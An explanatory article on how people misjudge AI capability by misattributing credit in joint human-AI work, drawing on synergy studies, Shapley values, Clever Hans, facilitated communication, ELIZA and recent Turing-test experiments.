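# Misattributed credit in human-AI collaboration and its effect on judgments of AI capability

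## Joint work, credit and capability

Credit in human-AI collaboration is misattributed when people are wrong about what a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system each contributed to their joint work. This matters beyond fairness because people use joint results to judge what AI systems can do. Someone who has done well with a chatbot uses that experience to decide how far to trust it next time. Companies train and rank models on ratings of conversations that the raters helped to steer. Evaluators look at what a system has achieved, often with help, and infer what it could achieve elsewhere.

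Suppose an analyst has to report on a town's bus service. The analyst knows which routes lose money and why, types a page of notes into a chatbot, gets back a fluent draft, deletes two invented figures, reorders the argument and sends the report to the council. The council is impressed. It might wonder who made the report as good as it is, who deserves praise for it, and what the analyst or the chatbot could have produced alone.

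A participant's causal contribution is the difference between the joint outcome and what would have happened without that participant. The draft would have been generic without the notes, and the report would perhaps have been late and dull without the chatbot. Both made a difference, and both may have been indispensable.

Praise also depends on effort, honesty, skill, and what the job required, so a full record of who wrote which sentence would not settle how much praise someone deserves. The position paper *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) makes this point about tools that trace AI involvement in a piece of work. A trace can show where the AI influenced the work, but not whether that influence was legitimate, whether it should reduce the person's professional credit, or who is accountable for any harm.

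Capability is a separate matter, because it concerns what the chatbot would have written without notes or anyone to catch the invented figures. The finished report is weak evidence of that, however closely the council reads it. The analyst may deserve all the praise even if the chatbot wrote most of the text, and the chatbot may have been essential to a report it could never have produced alone.

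### Solo scores, team scores and synergy

Suppose a person scores H on a task alone, a model scores M alone, and the two score T together, all on the same scale. Uplift is T minus H, the improvement over the person working alone. Synergy is T minus the larger of H and M, the improvement over whichever does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call these "human augmentation" and "human-AI synergy". For decisions that are simply right or wrong, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) defines synergy as the final decision being correct more often than either the AI's own answer or the person's own answer.

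Suppose that on a 100-point task the person scores H = 40 alone, the model scores M = 20 alone, and together they score T = 80. Uplift is 80 − 40 = 40. Synergy is also 40, because the person is the stronger party. If the solo scores were reversed, uplift would be 60 and synergy would still be 40. Observers who see only the 80 overstate the model's ability fourfold if they credit the whole score to the model, and the person's ability twofold if they credit it to the person.

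*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) shows how much this can distort a comparison between models. It analysed answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from 667 people, who worked first alone and then with one of two language models. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) got 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B (a small Meta model from the same year) got 39%. Working with Llama raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points, and working with GPT-4o by an estimated 24.

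Adding those gains to the human average puts the teams at roughly 72% and 80%. These figures are approximate because the gains come from a statistical model that adjusts for question difficulty. The two models are 32 points apart alone but only about 8 points apart when each has a human partner. Ranking them by their users' results would show little difference between them and would overrate Llama by far more than GPT-4o. Synergy was about 16 points with Llama, where the person was the better solo performer, and 8 or 9 with GPT-4o, so it ranks the models in the opposite order. Riedl and Weidmann use "AI synergy" for the gain over the person alone, which is uplift in the terms used by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone.

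The team score also depends on how well the person works with AI, which is partly separate from how well they do the task alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimated these two abilities as separate traits for each participant. In the subsample where they measured solo ability best, the two correlated at 0.64, so solo ability leaves much of the variation in collaborative ability unexplained. A model tested with skilled collaborators will therefore look better than the same model tested with less skilled ones.

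Studies do not usually find positive synergy. The 2024 meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone but worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed it up in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to gather newer experiments, all with generative AI. They found the same pattern in 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and fell short of the better solo performer by 0.35.

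That second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters had measured the AI working alone. For most of the results, we can't tell whether the human and AI together did better than the AI alone or only better than the human alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the 171 may differ systematically from the rest, and the experiments vary so widely that the average predicts little about any one application.

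Conversation may partly explain how the gains in the multiple-choice study fit with these averages. In that study, people improved on their solo performance even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they cannot simply have been copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an older dataset in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not reply. Those people gained almost entirely by deferring to the AI when it was right, and they did worse than people working alone on every item that the AI got wrong. This is suggestive, but two models and one kind of test are not enough evidence to overturn the existing literature. Synergy needs to be measured case by case, using all three scores.

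### Dividing a joint score

People nonetheless want a single answer to "how much of this was the AI?" The standard answer in game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction, is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. A participant's Shapley value is the amount that participant adds on joining the group, averaged over every possible order in which the participants could join one at a time.

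Two parties can join in only two orders. If the person starts, the person adds 40 and the model then adds 80 − 40 = 40. If the model starts, it adds 20 and the person then adds 80 − 20 = 60. The person's average is (40 + 60)/2 = 50 and the model's is (40 + 20)/2 = 30, which add up to 80. In general, the model's share is ½[M + (T − H)] and the person's is ½[H + (T − M)], assuming that the score is zero when neither takes part. Each party's share is therefore its solo score plus half of the surplus, T − H − M, which is 20 here.

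The model's share of 30 is 50% higher than its solo score of 20, so even a division that everyone accepts as fair does not measure what the model can do alone.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives three axioms that only this formula satisfies together: the shares of those who matter to the outcome must add up to the total, relabelling the participants must not change anyone's share, and each participant's shares from two games must add up to their share from the combined game. The same entry notes that several authors have proposed alternative axioms. MathWorld gives a case where the result looks awkward, in which any two of three voters can win a prize of 1. Each voter's Shapley value is 1/3, so the formula allots any pair 2/3, yet that pair could exclude the other voter and collect the whole prize.

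Other conventions give different numbers for the 80-point task. Splitting the total in proportion to solo scores gives the person about 53 points and the model 27. Counting the points the team would lose if each party withdrew gives the person 60 and the model 40, for a sum of 100, which is more than the 80 the team scored. These last figures are closest to what people usually mean by a contribution, and contributions in this sense need not add up to the team's total.

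This problem gets worse as the interaction gets stronger. Suppose H and M are both zero while T stays at 80, as when two people hold the two keys to a safe. Removing either party would lose all 80 points. The Shapley value gives each party 40 because of its symmetry axiom, but the scores don't rule out a different split. Overlap causes the opposite problem. In the GPT-4o figures, the team loses about 9 points without the person and 24 without the model, so most of its 80% can't be credited to either in particular, because one or the other would have got it anyway. Neither case has a uniquely correct division of credit.

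### What each error does to a capability judgment

The most familiar mistake is to credit the model with the person's part. This raises the estimate of the model's capability, from 20 towards 80 in the worked example. The mistake is older than modern AI. Clever Hans, a horse, was credited with knowledge that his questioners had, and users of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, credited the program with understanding that they had supplied themselves.

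People can also credit themselves with the model's part. If someone who scores 40 alone and 80 with the model comes to believe they would score 70 alone, the apparent uplift shrinks from 40 points to 10. This makes the model look less useful than it was and the person look more able, at least until they have to work without it.

Another error is to overestimate the gain from working together, believing that the AI saved hours or improved the work when it did neither. This makes AI seem more useful as an assistant than it is, but need not change anyone's opinion of what the model could do unaided. A person who misjudges how well the team did may overrate both the AI's help and their own ability.

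Finally, people may take a model's solo score as a forecast of the team's score, which can be too high or too low. The forecast is 30 points too high if a model scores 90 alone and its users score 60 with it, but 60 points too low if the model scores 20 alone and the team scores 80. *AutoAnalysis* reports negative average synergy, which is some reason to expect forecasts to be too high where the model is stronger than the person, as is increasingly the case.

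### How people share out credit among themselves

Some of these errors also occur when people work without AI. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly (1979) asked 37 married couples to estimate separately how much of the responsibility each spouse bore for 20 household activities. On 16 of the 20, the two spouses' estimates added up to more than 100%. Ross and Sicoly favored the explanation that people recall their own contributions more easily than their partner's. Vanity does not fully explain the result, because people also over-claimed responsibility for things like starting arguments.

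Later work has supported the finding. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley report in *Many hands make overlooked work* that claims routinely sum to more than 100% and that the excess grows with group size. The total passed 140% in some teams of eight or more, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #40*. Over-claiming fell when participants first estimated what the others had done.

That remedy has a drawback. *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006) reports four experiments in which people who had contributed a lot became less satisfied, and less keen to collaborate again, after considering everyone else's share. A person and a chatbot make the smallest possible group, so group size alone would predict only mild over-claiming, but there is no colleague to dispute the share of credit the person claims.

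People judge others on more than output. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, found that responsibility judgments track both whether someone made a difference to the outcome and how important that person seemed beforehand. Effort also matters. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, compared people with language models on an imaginary game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant's force is their strength (the most force they could exert) times their effort (the fraction of that strength they use), and the box rises if their combined force reaches its weight. In one losing pair, both contestants had strength 5, but one used 20% effort and the other 60%, giving forces of 1 and 3 against a box of weight 5.

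The researchers gave 55 such scenarios to GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, asked them to assign credit or blame from 0 to 10, and compared the replies with people's answers from earlier experiments. When two contestants tried equally hard but one was stronger, people gave them similar credit, while the models favoured the stronger one. When the two produced equal force, people gave more credit to the weaker contestant, who had tried harder, while the models treated them alike. A formula combining actual effort with possible effort (whether either contestant could have changed the result by trying more or less) correlated with people's judgments at 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. Force alone best explained the models' replies.

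Giving credit for effort or for output does not measure capability. It is unclear what effort would mean for a chatbot. A judge who goes by effort will probably give more credit to an analyst who spent a weekend on the bus report than to one who spent ten minutes, even if the chatbot did the same work for both. A judge who goes by output will favour whichever party wrote more words, and may miss that deleting two figures made the report usable. These predictions extrapolate from a game that displayed every quantity on screen and in which both contestants were of the same kind.

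Models also match people more closely on credit than on blame. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 when the team succeeded and at 0.46 when it failed. *Actual or counterfactual?*, a follow-up by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, tested ten models from three companies and again found that they differed from people mainly on failures. Larger models came closer to people in those cases, but most still based their judgments on force. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may judge differently.

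## Clever Hans: a horse credited with its questioners' knowledge

In a Berlin courtyard in 1904, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was showing visitors a horse named Hans that seemed able to calculate. Hans tapped out his answers with his right forefoot. Asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. Von Osten had assigned numbers to letters, musical notes, playing cards and days of the week, so Hans also appeared to spell, analyse chords and know the calendar. Some teachers thought he was as capable as a child of 13 or 14.

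Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who explained the performance, concluded in *Clever Hans* (1911) that von Osten sincerely believed in it. Von Osten never charged admission, turned down a vaudeville company's offer of at least 30,000 marks a month, let other people work with the horse and asked for a scientific investigation. When Hans first failed a test that kept him from seeing his questioner, von Osten was astonished and flew into a rage at the horse, but by the next day he believed as firmly as ever.

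Carl Stumpf, the Berlin psychologist who directed the inquiry, first served on a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, that investigated whether anyone was deliberately signalling to the horse. On 12 September 1904 the commission reported that nobody was, and that it had also ruled out the kinds of unintentional signals trainers already knew. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, though the commission had not said so. They were convinced partly because Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made a secret code between master and horse seem unlikely.

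### Who knew the answer, and whom the horse could see

Stumpf then handed the experiments to Pfungst, who began by separating what Hans knew from what the people around him knew. The questioner knew the right answer in tests "with knowledge", while nobody present was supposed to know it in tests "without knowledge". A horse that could calculate should do equally well in both. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test so that nobody could blame Hans's failures on fatigue or sulking.

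To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Each man knew only his own number, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right. The men then told each other their numbers and repeated each problem, and he got 29 of 31 right.

Hans showed the same pattern in other tasks. He read 98% of numerals correctly when the questioner had seen the card and 8% when nobody had. He picked out the right written word in all 14 tests where the questioner knew the answer and in none of the 12 where the questioner didn't. Across all the series, he scored between 90% and 100% when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% otherwise. Pfungst attributed those few correct answers to chance.

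One apparent exception shows how easily a bystander can spoil such a test. Hans gave the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates although the questioner did not know the answers, but the horse's keeper was standing by and had known those four. When the experimenters moved on to more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out, Hans also failed.

These tests showed that Hans needed something from the people present, but not how it reached him. Pfungst therefore fitted him with blinders and had the questioner, who now always knew the answer, stand either out of sight or in view. Hans strained to see around the blinders, so Pfungst had to count some tests as uncertain.

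| Blinders | Hans saw the questioner | Uncertain | Hans did not see the questioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 89% of 56 correct | 18% of 11 correct | 6% of 35 correct |
| Small | 82% of 44 correct | 72% of 39 correct | 24% of 25 correct |

In the tests with large blinders, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Popular retellings often attribute these figures to the tests that compared questioners who knew the answer with questioners who did not.

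The small blinders had already misled people. Von Osten counted the tests in which Hans might have been able to see as tests in which he could not. Counted that way, Hans was right about half the time with his sight apparently blocked, which would have been good evidence that he did not need to see anybody.

In the terms used for human-AI teams, the tests in which the questioner did not know the answer measured the horse's solo score, and the ordinary performances measured a team score. Observers credited the horse with the team score. The questioners could do these sums themselves, so there was neither synergy nor uplift.

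### Tension and release

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. The questioner grew tense with expectation as the count neared the right number. At the right tap the tension broke, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped.

This also explained many of the horse's mistakes. The answer was one too low when the questioner relaxed too early, and one or more too high when the questioner concentrated too weakly. The horse often got large numbers wrong because few people could stay tense for long. Von Osten had an explanation for each kind of failure, such as stubbornness or a bad mood, so the errors did not weaken his belief.

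Pfungst then tested whether the movement controlled the tapping. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When asked for 3 plus 4, Hans tapped 14 because Pfungst did not move until then. Twenty-six tests of this kind came out the same way. They are some of the strongest evidence in the book because they show that Hans followed the movement even when it led to a wrong answer. They also disprove the claim, still sometimes made, that nobody ever produced wrong answers with deliberate cues.

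Skilled observers had looked for signals and missed these. Pfungst estimated that von Osten's head moved by no more than a fifth of a millimetre, and von Osten was a restless man who made many other movements at the same time. Hans could watch a questioner with one eye without turning his head, and his dark iris hid the direction of his gaze. The observers also had the wrong idea of what to look for. The circus manager knew the much coarser signals that trainers used. Stumpf admitted that he had expected some kind of faint whisper, because he could not believe that a horse would see a movement that an expert in horses had missed.

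People also remembered a few coincidences as proof that Hans could think for himself. One visitor, Count zu Castell, asked Hans for the date on 8 September, believing it was the 7th. Hans tapped eight times and seemed to have corrected him. Pfungst found seven such cases among a great many ordinary errors. He thought that in most of the cases he could reconstruct, a lapse in the questioner's concentration had happened to cancel out the questioner's mistake about the answer.

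### The experimenter as questioner and as horse

Pfungst had got correct answers from Hans before he knew what the cue was, so he had been giving it himself without knowing. He still made the movements involuntarily after he discovered them. He learned to make them on purpose and could hold them back with effort, but he later reported that suppressing them had become no easier. For a while he thought he could interrupt Hans by shouting, but the shouting had no effect once he learned to do it without moving.

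Pfungst then played the horse's role in the laboratory. Twenty-five people, including children of five and six, stood beside him one at a time and concentrated on a number while he tapped with his right hand. He stopped when he saw what he took to be the signal to stop. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, and none of the twenty-five worked out what he was watching. With the better subjects, he could tell whether they had thought of a sum as 3 + 2 or 2 + 3, because they made a smaller jerk after the first number.

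In another series, people looked at or thought of one of several sheets of paper, and Pfungst named the right one from the direction of their head and eyes. One woman believed this was telepathy. She made much the same mistake as von Osten, since both unknowingly revealed what they were thinking and took the correct response for a power in the one who answered.

Levers attached to the subjects' heads recorded upward jerks averaging about one millimetre. Pfungst reacted to them in about three tenths of a second, close to his estimate of the horse's reaction time. The laboratory work therefore showed that people other than von Osten also gave the cue, and that a person with no special gift could, with practice, do what Hans did.

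### The wrong ability

Hans could reliably read people's movements from up to three and a half metres away, even movements so small that experienced horsemen refused to believe in them. Pfungst thought Hans was the first animal shown by experiment to have such keen perception. Observers correctly saw that something unusual was happening, but they overrated his arithmetic, at which he was no better than chance, and overlooked his eyesight. Later writers compared Hans to language models whose prompters knew the answer.

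The control tests a horse when nobody who can influence it knows the answer. If the horse answers correctly, it must have worked the answer out or remembered it. If it fails, it lacked something that people had been supplying. Failure doesn't show what they supplied, so Pfungst also needed the blinders and the deliberate cues. Nor does it show that Hans was stupid, or whether different teaching could have produced a horse that counts. Pfungst doubted that it could, but warned against drawing general conclusions about animal minds from one confined and oddly educated horse.

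The test is uninformative when the animal fails whether or not the questioner knows the answer. This happened with the horses of Karl Krall, a jeweller from Elberfeld who inherited Hans in 1909 and trained others that seemed to extract square and cube roots. Vezzani (2013) recounts in *The Elberfeld Horses* that the psychologist Édouard Claparède tested them in 1913, and they got almost everything wrong under both conditions. Krall said the horses had to like their visitors. He turned down all three of Pfungst's requests to study them.

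Using a questioner who doesn't know the answer does not rule out cues either, if somebody else can signal. The writer Maurice Maeterlinck reported that, alone with the horses, he drew cards without looking at them and the horses tapped the correct total. A Danish conjurer, Faustinus Edelberg, later found that one of the horses, Muhamed, answered correctly only when he could perceive a groom named Albert, who could signal from outside the stable with a slight shake of the head. Unlike von Osten, Albert seems to have known he was signalling. Vezzani suggests that this could explain Maeterlinck's result. Albert would have had to see the cards, which nobody established. Krall stopped Edelberg's investigation before it was complete.

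### Helpers who did the typing

The same error did far more harm when the supposed author was a person. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of someone with little or no speech, often because of autism, while that person types. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, and it spread in the United States from about 1990. People who had never used language seemed to produce fluent sentences. Most helpers believed they were only steadying the typist's hand or arm.

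Researchers tested this by giving the two partners different information. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, worked with 12 autistic people and nine helpers. Each partner saw a picture hidden from the other, sometimes the same picture and sometimes a different one. The disabled person then tried to type the name of their picture with the helper's support. When the pictures differed, no pair typed the name of the disabled person's picture, and some typed the name of the helper's.

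Showing the helper a different picture is a stronger test than showing the helper nothing. A helper who knows nothing may produce no answer or a garbled one, which supporters can blame on anxiety or the strain of being tested. A different picture can lead to a specific wrong answer that points to the helper as its source. Pfungst had done something similar when he and Stumpf stood by the horse thinking of different numbers. In ten tests, Hans tapped Pfungst's number every time.

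Some facilitated messages accused relatives of sexual abuse, and investigators at first treated these accusations as the disabled person's own testimony. Misattributing these messages also inflated estimates of disabled people's language abilities and drew attention away from their actual abilities, including any way they could communicate without a helper.

In *Clever Hands*, Daniel Wegner, Valerie Fuller and Betsy Sparrow (2003) reproduced the helper's mistake in the laboratory with people who had no stake in the method. A participant sat beside a partner and rested two fingers on the partner's fingers, which lay on a "yes" key and a "no" key. The participant believed they were both hearing the same simple factual questions through headphones. The participant had to sense the partner's slight, unconscious movements and press the key the partner seemed to be choosing. The partner was actually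 working for the experimenters, heard no questions and gave no answers.

Participants nevertheless answered about 87% of the easy questions correctly, where guessing would have given 50%. The partner contributed nothing to those answers, yet on average participants gave the partner about 37% of the credit for them. The experimenters had told participants to expect movements from the partner, and the study was partly about strong expectations of that kind. The exact percentage probably depends on that expectation, so 37% is not a general rate at which people give away credit. The result does show that ordinary people can produce an intelligent answer and feel that it came partly from someone else, without any wish to deceive.

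### A dog that passed

Excluding the cue does not always make the ability disappear. The owners of Rico, a border collie in Germany, said he knew the names of more than 200 objects, mostly toys. Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Julia Fischer (2004), in *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog*, tested him with the Hans case in mind. They divided 200 of the objects into 20 sets of ten and laid out one set at a time in a room while Rico and his owner waited next door. An experimenter chose two of the ten at random, and the owner asked Rico for them one after the other. Rico went into the other room alone to find each one.

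The owner knew which object was correct, but Rico could not see the owner or the experimenter while choosing. As with Hans's blinders, this meant that no glance or change of posture could guide him. He brought back the correct object 37 times out of 40. Picking at random from ten objects would have given about four correct choices.

The researchers then put a new object among seven familiar ones and had the owner ask for it by a name Rico had never heard. Rico fetched the new object in 7 of 10 sessions, apparently reasoning that the unfamiliar name could not belong to anything he already knew. To check that he was not simply drawn to novelty, the researchers had the owner ask for a familiar object first, and Rico left the new one where it was.

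The psychologist Paul Bloom questioned whether the dog Rico understood a word as the name of a thing or only as part of a command to fetch it. His question was about how to describe Rico's ability, which, unlike the horse's arithmetic, remained when nobody was in sight to help.

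## ELIZA: users who supplied the program's understanding

Just as the people who questioned Hans gave him answers they already knew, users of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, supplied most of the sense in its replies. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he meant it as a platform for research on how people and machines converse, though people now remember it as the first chatbot. Weizenbaum published the full set of rules for its best-known role, so anyone can work out which words in its replies came from the user.

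### How a sentence became a reply

ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords listed in a script (Weizenbaum, 1966). The largest script Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords. Each keyword had a rank, and the highest-ranking one in the sentence determined the reply. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains the keywords "I" and "everybody". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who use the word often have someone particular in mind, so ELIZA could reply with a question about who that was. In the published script, "computer" and "machine" rank highest and trigger questions such as "Do computers worry you".

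ELIZA then tried the patterns attached to that keyword until one matched. It used the pattern to split the sentence into pieces and a template to build a new sentence from some of them. Each pattern had several templates, which the program used in turn to avoid repeating itself.

One user typed, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA found no keyword before the comma, so it deleted "Well". It then changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you". The first pattern for "my" requires a word from a list of relatives, which does not include "boyfriend", so ELIZA used the next pattern, which accepts any sentence containing "your". The template printed "your" and everything after it, giving "Your boyfriend made you come here". The user had written the whole reply except for the two swapped pronouns.

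The same sentence also triggered a memory rule. Whenever "my" was the leading keyword, ELIZA stored a second version of the sentence with a stock phrase in front. Twelve messages later the user typed only "Bullies", which contains no keyword, and ELIZA printed the stored version. The reply reads as though a therapist had noticed a link between bullies and the boyfriend, but ELIZA would have printed it at that point in response to any input without a keyword.

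| User's message | Words in the reply that came from the user | Words that came from the script |
|---|---|---|
| The boyfriend sentence | boyfriend made … come here | your, you |
| "I am unhappy" | unhappy | Do you think coming here will help you not to be |
| "Bullies" | boyfriend made … come here (from the earlier message) | Does that have anything to do with the fact that your … you |

The words "coming here" in the second reply are part of a template for anyone who reports being sad, unhappy, depressed or sick, though they seem to refer to the boyfriend's insistence. Weizenbaum (1967) wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that any continuity readers had noticed in this dialogue was illusory, except in the last reply.

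The user also helped by typing sentences that suited the rules. When she wrote that her mother took care of her, ELIZA responded with "Who else in your family takes care of you?" If she had instead written "My mother gave birth to me in Ohio", the same template would have produced "Who else in your family gave birth to you in Ohio?"

### A role that excused ignorance

The DOCTOR script imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist knows what boats are and has a reason for asking. The patient supplies this assumption, as well as the insight and background knowledge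 they then attribute to the therapist.

ELIZA also made no claims that a user could check. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* points out that the program kept some of the user's own sentences but never recorded a judgment about the user. It could reply "Your father," for example, where a therapist might say "You resent your father" and be wrong.

Weizenbaum reports that new users also had instructions to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. When they did step out, the replies quickly got worse. The users were therefore helping to keep the conversation plausible, at Weizenbaum's request.

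Weizenbaum did not think that relying on users to supply the understanding was a good way to build a useful program. He wrote in 1966 that the real test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything it heard. A later version openly asked the user for some of the knowledge it lacked. Given formulas for areas and told that a ball had a radius of 10, it asked whether to treat the ball as a circle. When the user said no, it asked about a sphere, and when the user said yes, it calculated the surface area. The transcript shows exactly where the user supplied the missing knowledge.

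### What Weizenbaum said users did

In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He didn't say how many, or what the others thought. The following year he added the story the program is now famous for. His secretary had watched him work on it for a long time and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room.

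Weizenbaum drew a much stronger conclusion in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In passages quoted by Berry and Ciston (2024), he recalled his surprise at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with ELIZA. He wrote that short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

This evidence is anecdotal, and Weizenbaum himself called the secretary's story an anecdote. He gave no counts, did not describe how he chose his subjects and had no comparison group. The secretary may have wanted privacy because her employer was watching her type, not because she believed ELIZA understood her. *Beyond humanism* objects more generally to treating such users as deluded, since most people who form attachments to chatbots know they are talking to software.

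Berry and Ciston compared the published dialogue with papers in the MIT archives and found signs that it had been tidied before publication. In a version from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, and her mother is not mentioned. They think that Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations and that later writers often confused the user in the dialogue with the secretary.

Another program of the period faced a more formal test. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf report that psychiatrists and computer scientists could not tell a computer simulation of a paranoid patient from real patients. This role, too, could hide a program's failures, because readers who expect suspicion and abrupt changes of subject may take them for symptoms.

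The name "ELIZA effect" came later, and in 1995 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described the effect as people's readiness to see "far more understanding than is warranted" in words that computers string together. ELIZA's rules show that users who credited it with understanding were wrong, but Weizenbaum's stories cannot show how common that belief was.

### Advice from random numbers

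An experiment that predates ELIZA gives better evidence of how much meaning a listener can supply. In *Common sense knowledge of social structures*, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel (1967) describes recruiting ten undergraduates for what he presented as research into new ways of giving personal advice. Each student explained a problem to a "counsellor" in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom and recorded a comment in private. The counsellor was an experimenter giving answers that had been set in advance using a table of random numbers.

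The students took the answers as advice. One Jewish student asked whether he should keep dating a girl who was not Jewish. When the answer was "no", he reflected that an outsider might see things he had missed. When a later answer contradicted an earlier one, students supposed that the adviser had since learned more or had meant something different by the first answer. They also waited for later answers to clarify earlier ones. Garfinkel called this the documentary method of interpretation, in which people treat each remark as evidence of an underlying pattern and then use the pattern to interpret the remark.

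The counsellor's answers did not depend on the questions, so any fit between them was chance or the student's work. This is a stricter condition than ELIZA's, since ELIZA at least returned the user's own words. But the experiment had serious limits. It involved only ten students and no comparison group that received real advice, so nobody can say how much better real advice would have seemed. Garfinkel had also told the students that the adviser was in training and would do his best, which gave them good reason to look for sense in the answers. Asking them to comment after every answer further invited them to interpret answers they might otherwise have dismissed.

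Garfinkel worked with ELIZA in 1967 and 1968, and with a related program, LYRIC, in 1969. He thought the programs felt human because they exploited the same habits of interpretation that people need to understand each other, and he did not think ELIZA's users were deluded. People fill gaps in human conversation too, and are usually right to, because the other person normally did mean something.

### Repair

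The sociologist Harry Collins extended this idea from conversation to machines in general. In the abstract of a 2013 talk, reproduced by the software-testing site DevelopSense, he called computers "social prostheses". A replacement heart doesn't do exactly what the original did, and the body compensates. Collins argued that the people around a computer similarly make up the difference between what it does and what the person it replaced did. He called this repair, and people do it so habitually that they afterwards credit the machine with the result.

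Collins's example is the pocket calculator. Suppose someone who is 5 feet 9 inches tall wants to know their height in centimetres. They convert it to 69 inches, recall that an inch is 2.54 centimetres and multiply the two numbers on the calculator. The display shows 175.26, but they write down 175 because they know that nobody measures height to a tenth of a millimetre. On many basic calculators, dividing 1 by 3 and multiplying by 3 gives 0.9999999, which the user reads as 1. Most people would say that the calculator worked out these answers.

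The calculator did do the multiplication, though, probably faster and more reliably than its owner would have. Without the person's repair, the answer would be 175.26, which is too precise but still useful. Most of ELIZA's replies would be a rearranged sentence and a stock phrase if the user didn't interpret them. Repair therefore accounts for a much larger share of the result with ELIZA than with the calculator.

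One way to measure the user's contribution is to give the machine's raw output to someone who can't repair it. A person who had never used the metric system might report 175.26 on a form. Someone new to the town would have left the invented figures in the bus report.

Chatbots now also repair what users write, usually answering the question a user meant to ask despite misspellings, missing words or a muddled description. A user who doesn't notice this may take credit for having asked clearly.

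### Three interviews and a mirror

Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, made a similar argument about large language models in *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2022). He suggested that their apparent intelligence may be "a mirror that reflects the intelligence of the interviewer". In Turing's original test, a person questions a machine to find out whether it can pass for human. If Sejnowski is right, the conversation may reveal more about the person than about the machine.

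He started from three published interviews that had led to incompatible conclusions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive, told Google's LaMDA model stories about children in a playground and asked what each child would be thinking. He was impressed by its social understanding. Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked OpenAI's GPT-3 nonsensical questions, such as the record time for crossing the English Channel on foot. It gave a time, and Hofstadter concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, asked LaMDA whether it wanted more people at the company to know that it was sentient. It said yes, and Lemoine came to believe that it was.

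Each interviewer got roughly the answers their questions invited. Lemoine's question contained the claim he later took the answer to support, much as a questioner's posture cued Hans to stop. These three cases can suggest the mirror hypothesis but cannot test it, because the model varied along with the interviewer and the people involved chose which exchanges to publish.

Unlike a mirror, GPT-3 also contributed something its users had not supplied. Users had found that if they told GPT-3 in advance that it could reject nonsensical questions, it rejected many of them and still answered sensible ones. The effect of their instruction fits Sejnowski's view that the interviewer matters. But the instruction did not specify which questions were nonsense, so the model had to make that distinction itself.

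### Has anyone measured the user's share?

Users can make a conversation look better in different ways, and each needs its own test. If they read too much into the replies, as Garfinkel's students did, then readers with no stake in the conversation should be less impressed by the transcript. If users quietly correct the replies, the uncorrected text should be worse than the corrected version. A skilled user may also ask questions that draw better text out of the model. Outside readers will then agree that the text is good, and the user's contribution will show only when other people use the same model.

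Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested different AI systems with the same pool of users. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play a shy young person who used slang, and they chose ELIZA in 23% of its games.

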